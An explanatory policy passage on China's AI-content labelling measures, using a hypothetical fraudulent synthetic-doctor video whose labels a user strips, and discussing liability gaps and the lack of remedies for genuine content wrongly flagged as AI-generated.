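### A video that loses its labels

Suppose someone uses an app to create a video in which an invented doctor recommends a food supplement. The doctor's face is synthetic, so the app must add an explicit label. If the frame is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, the label's text must be at least 54 pixels tall and appear at the start of the video for at least two seconds. The app also writes the implicit label into the file, and both labels must remain when the user downloads it.

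The user then cuts the opening seconds, converts the video to another format in a way that erases the file data, and uploads it to a video platform. The platform has to check for an implicit label, and what it does next depends on what it finds:

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the video |
|---|---|
| An implicit label in the file data | AI-generated |
| No implicit label, but the user declares that AI made the video | Possibly AI-generated |
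| Neither of these, but an explicit label or other signs of AI | Suspected AI-generated |

The implicit label is gone, so the first row no longer applies. The platform must remind users to declare synthetic content, and the video would still get the "possibly" notice if the user declared it, but this user doesn't. The platform can then identify the video only by detecting signs of AI in the picture or sound. If its software misses them, the video appears with no notice and viewers may take the doctor for a real person.

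The user has broken the rules twice, by failing to declare the video and deliberately removing its labels. The measures also prohibit supplying tools for removing labels. But the authorities would first have to notice that the video was synthetic, and the user has erased the reference number, which was the easiest way to trace it.

Labels can also disappear without bad intent, for example when someone records a video from a screen. A user can lawfully get a file with no explicit label by asking the provider for one and accepting responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record for at least six months.

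The ease of removing labels is therefore a serious weakness against fraud, one of the problems the rules are meant to address. An expert interpretation on the Huanqiu news site (2025) supports the label system partly because AI content is easy to alter and recombine, which makes its source hard to trace, but easy alteration also makes labels easy to lose. Labels work better for the much larger number of people who have no reason to hide that they used AI. Requiring watermarks would help with simple format changes, but a determined user could still damage a watermark or choose a model that does not add one.

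### Who is responsible for a wrong label?

Chinese legal scholars have criticised the measures on other grounds. *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations* finds that the duties of different parties overlap, that the standards for meeting them are inconsistent and that there are no rules on remedies. It also finds that how a missing label should affect liability is difficult to determine when AI content infringes someone's rights.

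In the case of the invented doctor, the app, the user and the platform all have labelling duties. Some overlap is useful because the platform still checks the file if the earlier labels are gone. But it makes responsibility harder to assign when a viewer buys the supplement and wants compensation. The app can show that it labelled the file, and the platform can argue that its detector found nothing. The user is clearly at fault but may be impossible to find. The measures set no minimum accuracy for detection, so it is hard to say whether the platform did enough.

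The lack of a remedy is a stronger objection because it affects people who have done nothing wrong. A photographer may upload a genuine picture of a flood and find it labelled "suspected AI-generated", and news editors might then reject it. The measures do not set out how the photographer can challenge the label, how quickly the platform must reply or who pays for lost work. Even a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures would mislabel 10,000 in every million.

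The article recommends clearer limits on each party's duties, principles for handling wrong labels, and some exceptions as the technology develops. It also warns against extending liability for missing labels too far in infringement cases. That seems sensible, since a platform facing heavy damages for every video it failed to label would have reason to mark almost anything doubtful as suspected AI. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would help the photographer without creating that incentive, and regulators could require one without changing how the labels work.
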